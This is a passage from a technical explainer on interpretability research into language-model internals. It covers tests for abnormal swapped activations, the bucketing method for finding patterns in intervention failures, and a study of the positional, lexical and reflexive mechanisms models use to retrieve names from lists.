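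In one proposed check, the researcher finds normal states close to the swapped one that have the values the candidate expects, and fits a flat surface through them. The part of the swapped state that lies off this surface is the abnormal part. The researcher then adds the abnormal part to many normal states. If the output hardly changes for any of them, the abnormal part is probably harmless.

The check can miss effects that appear only in some contexts. In a larger version of the constructed network, a network with a swapped state output A when a separate context value was below 0.75, and C when it was higher. Without the swap, the network never output C when the context value was below 1.

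Grant and colleagues also reduced the problem directly by adding a term to the alignment's training loss that pulls each swapped state towards the average of normal states with the expected values. On Alpaca, giving this term a small weight made the swapped activations more normal without lowering interchange accuracy.

In an artificial classification task, the distance from normal activations also helped to predict failures on new inputs. Across 30 trained alignments, this distance accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on classes that the search hadn't used. This is only a correlation in a simple setting, but it means that a failure to generalize may come from the swap rather than a change of mechanism.

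Researchers could apply this to a residual by comparing the distances for failed and successful swaps, then repeating the search with the extra term. If swaps still fail when the activations are close to normal, abnormal activations become a less likely explanation. However, the extra term isn't neutral between candidates, because the candidate determines which normal states have the "expected" values.

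### Bucketing the inputs

Once these checks are done, the next step is to look for a pattern in the remaining failures. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. They align one variable of the candidate with part of the network's activations.
3. They swap that part between every pair of inputs, and link two inputs if the candidate predicts the result in both directions.
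4. They extract groups, or "buckets", in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are linked. To find one, they start from a well-connected input and keep adding the input that leaves the highest share of pairs linked. They try ten starting points, set aside the largest group, and repeat the search on the remaining inputs.
5. They train a classifier to predict which bucket an unseen input belongs to.

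The classifier can use labels that people understand, such as which item a question asks about. It can also use features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input.

Because of the threshold in the fourth step, accuracy of about 98 percent within a bucket is partly built into the method. The size of the buckets, what their inputs have in common, and whether the classifier works on new inputs are more informative.

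### A hidden variable in a logic task

Li and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2 small, trained to answer a true-or-false question about six tokens. Let A mean that the third and fifth tokens differ, B that the first and sixth differ, and C that the second and fourth match. The right answer is "(A and B) or C". The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" always gives the same answer, so Li and colleagues couldn't tell from the network's 99.7 percent accuracy which formula it used.

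The researchers started with the trivial algorithm and looked for places where it partly fit the network. At one token in layer 7, its interchange accuracy was 0.78. Bucketing split the inputs there by whether "A and B" was true. Swaps nearly always worked within each bucket but often failed between buckets.

This is what would happen if that part of the network stored only C. When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, so copying C looks just like copying the answer. When "A and B" is true, the answer is true whatever C is, so swaps within that bucket can't fail. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, the expected score is

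$$1-\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}}_{\text{source's C is false}}\times\underbrace{2\times\tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{3}{4}}_{\text{inputs differ on "A and B"}}=0.81$$

The measured 0.78 is close to this, so one missing variable explains nearly the whole residual.

Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the candidate as a separate variable. The variable fit almost perfectly at one place in layer 7 and partly at another in layer 5. Bucketing the inputs at the layer 5 place produced a group in which A was always false, which suggested splitting "A and B" into A and B. By repeating the method, they recovered the whole formula "(A and B) or C", starting from the answer alone.

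They conclude that the network uses this formula rather than the equivalent one. The near-perfect fit for "A and B" supports this, but they don't report searching for "A or C" or "B or C". As in the small XOR networks, both formulas could fit the same network in different places.

The example also shows that a clean split can appear even if the network doesn't switch between algorithms. On this account, the network stores C in the same place for every input and later combines it with "A and B". The buckets appeared because the candidate equated C with the answer.

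### A language subspace that works only within a language

The results on the language of cities are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used MDAS to find a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B where an intervention would change a city's language without changing facts such as its country or time zone. They kept only prompts the model answered correctly, but interchange accuracy on new prompts was just 14.3 percent, and only about 10 percent of pairs were linked.

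Bucketing produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an accuracy of about 98 percent. Most of the remaining swaps failed. A classifier using internal features predicted the bucket of unseen cities with 90 percent accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS had separated a few major languages but had not found a general representation of language.

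A simpler explanation is that the subspace had almost no effect on language. Swapping between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace that does nothing passes every test in the English bucket. It would also fail nearly every swap between languages. If 25 percent of the cities were English-speaking, 20 percent were Spanish-speaking and each of the rest had a different language, such a subspace would link about 10 percent of the pairs (0.25² + 0.20²).

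The classifier doesn't rule this out, because the model represents which language people speak in a city whether or not MDAS found the right subspace. Other results on *RAVEL* also suggest a poor alignment. Arad and colleagues report much higher scores for the same fact in the same model, although these are averages over several sets of prompts and aren't directly comparable with the 14.3 percent. The pattern in the failures is real, but weak evidence that Llama handles English and Spanish by a different mechanism from other languages.

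### Three ways to retrieve a name

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies a case where the evidence for several mechanisms is much stronger. After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model can answer "Who loves pie?" Earlier research suggested that the model finds the position of "pie" in the list, then retrieves the name at that position. This account worked well for lists with two or three groups, but less well for longer lists.

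Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared it with two alternatives:

- The positional mechanism stores which group the question is about, such as the second.
- The lexical mechanism stores the word in the question, then retrieves whatever belongs with it.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer, then follows the pointer to the answer's place in the text.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because these models read from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before it has seen "tea", so it can't attach "tea" to "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", it can store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and retrieve that pointer when the question mentions tea.

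All three mechanisms give the right answer to an ordinary question, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of inputs to tell them apart. In one pair, the base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The source input is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. They copied the source's entire state at the last token into the base, just before the model retrieved the answer.

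| Mechanism | What the swap carries over | Predicted answer in the base |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | Nothing | tea |

With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism explained nearly all the answers when the copied position was at the beginning or end, but only about 20 percent when it was in the middle. Many of the other answers matched the lexical or reflexive mechanism. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last.

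Some answers matched none of the three mechanisms. Most of these came from positions close to the copied one, so a swap that carried over position 10 might produce the word from position 9 or 11. This looks like an imprecise version of the positional mechanism rather than a fourth mechanism.

The reflexive mechanism needed another test because the answer it predicts is also the source's own answer. The swap might have carried over the finished answer, as the trivial algorithm would predict. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word that didn't appear in the base. The model didn't output "cod" after the swap, which makes sense if the swap copied a pointer to a word that wasn't there. The same swap one layer later did make the model output "cod", which ruled out the possibility that the model never outputs answers that are missing from the text.

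### Separating the mixture from the blur

To measure how much each mechanism contributes, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined them in one formula. It gives each group i in the list a score, which determines the probability that the model will answer with the word from that group:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

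$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and its width σ depends on the position. The other two terms each add to the score of a single group. The weights w determine how much each mechanism matters, and the lexical and reflexive weights vary with the position.

They made 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They fitted the formula to 70 percent of the combinations and kept the rest for choosing settings and testing. The table shows how similar the formula's predictions were to the real averages in Gemma-2-2B on questions about musicians. A similarity of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

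| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, without the positional blur | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
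| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On average, the full mixture scored 0.95, exact position alone scored 0.44, and a uniform guess scored 0.50. Exact position did worse than guessing because it puts all the probability on one answer, while the model often spreads it over several.

The other rows show that the original explanation's residual came partly from two other mechanisms, lexical and reflexive, and partly from a blurred version of the first. Removing only the blur lowers the average from 0.95 to 0.85, and removing only the lexical and reflexive mechanisms lowers it to 0.76. These drops aren't exact shares of the residual, because the mechanisms overlap and the formula adjusts its weights each time.

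A similarity of 0.95 describes how closely the formula predicts the average distribution over many swaps, not the percentage of individual answers it gets right, and even a uniform guess scores about 0.5. But the formula had only 44 adjustable numbers for 20 groups, far too few to memorize thousands of distributions. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the bell curve with the positional distributions they had measured in the model, the average similarity rose only to about 0.97, so the bell curve captured most of the shape of the blur.

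The blur also appeared in a test without swaps. Simple classifiers easily read the first and last positions from the model's activations but confused the middle ones, more so in longer lists. This supports the view that the network itself represents the middle positions imprecisely.

### How widely the mixture holds

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They ran all nine on two tasks, and two of them on all ten tasks, which included questions about boxes, sports and laboratory experiments. The general pattern was the same throughout. They fitted the formula only to the two models they had run on all ten tasks, using two tasks for each, and the similarity ranged from 0.92 to 0.96.

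The positional mechanism became less reliable for groups in the middle of the list as the number of groups increased from 3 to 20. Adding filler text to shorter lists, so that every prompt was equally long, made little difference. The earlier studies of two or three groups had therefore tested the positional explanation where it works best.

Much more filler, about 10,000 tokens in total, did change the mixture, however. It weakened the lexical mechanism and blurred the positional one even more. The format of the prompt may matter too. Tang and colleagues found a similar positional blur when Gemma models tracked objects in boxes, but much less of it, if any, when the prompt included two worked examples.

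Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, later measured the mixture in 22 models. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 models that supply information about word order in the same way at every layer. In each of the other nine, which vary how they supply it between layers, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was the most common.

In a controlled comparison of three small networks with the same training settings, removing word-order information from the layers with access to all the earlier text cut the ratio of positional to other answers from 0.30 to 0.14. Restricting some layers to recent text, but keeping the word-order information, didn't reduce the ratio. This is strong evidence that the positional mechanism is separate from the other two, because reducing the information it needs shifted the balance towards them.

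In 17 to 32 percent of cases, these small networks still gave answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted. The share tended to be higher in networks that relied more on position, as would be expected if many of these answers came from the positional blur. Enouen and Galhotra's comparison doesn't break these answers down by distance from the copied position, so some could have another cause.

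### What bucketing adds to this case

Li and colleagues applied bucketing to the positional explanation in Gemma-2-2B, using lists of ten groups that described people filling containers with liquids. The model answered more than 98 percent of the questions correctly, but only 24 percent of the pairs were linked. The main bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three groups and the last one, and most questions about the other six were left over.

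This was very unlikely to happen by chance. If 24 percent of the pairs among the 512 prompts had been linked at random, even a fully linked group of nine would have been very rare. Four of the ten positions would normally account for about 200 prompts. Swaps between different positions should also change the answer, so a part of the network with no effect couldn't have passed most of the tests in this bucket, though it could have in the English one.

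Li and colleagues then trained two classifiers to assign unseen prompts to the bucket, one using position labels and the other using internal features. Among the prompts selected by the first, interchange accuracy was 90 percent, and 81 percent of pairs worked in both directions. For the second, these figures were 98 and 97 percent. The position of the group therefore largely explains where the positional mechanism works, but the model's activations contain further information about when it will fail.

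Researchers found this boundary by bucketing, without having to guess that position mattered. Bucketing tested only the positional explanation, so it couldn't show what the model does in the middle of the list. Researchers needed pairs of inputs on which the other mechanisms predicted different words to find that out.

### Telling a second mechanism from a poor alignment

A second mechanism and a poor alignment can both cause failures that follow a clear pattern, so predicting the failures with a classifier isn't enough to tell the two apart.

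The entity-retrieval study largely avoids this problem because Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the whole state at the last token, so they had no subspace to learn badly. The model had also produced the copied state itself when it ran on the source, although that state might still have been unusual in combination with the base's other tokens. Finally, the alternative mechanisms predicted particular wrong answers. A poor alignment would not explain why the model outputs "ale" when the lexical mechanism predicts "ale" and "pie" when the reflexive one predicts "pie".

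Disabling a suspected mechanism is another useful test. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that the lexical or reflexive mechanism would look for a word missing from the base, the model relied on position instead, and its answers spread around the copied position. Changing one particular word would be unlikely to have this effect if the failures had come from a poor alignment.

When the candidate needs a learned subspace, researchers can repeat the search on the inputs where it fails. For example, "X and Y first" might work in the addition task when X is 6 or less but fail when X is greater. If a new search finds a subspace that works for both ranges, the first alignment was poor. If it finds one that works only for large X, the network may store the same sum differently for those inputs. If it finds nothing, but "Y and Z first" predicts the network's answers on new pairs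 with large X, a second mechanism becomes the better explanation. As a control, researchers should run the same extra search for a deliberately false candidate.

Some failures may remain unpredictable even after researchers identify the mechanisms. In the entity-retrieval study, the formula predicts that a swap to a middle position will often produce a word from a nearby group, but it can't predict the exact word for a particular swap. That part of the residual is noise for now, although a better account of how the network represents middle positions might make it predictable.
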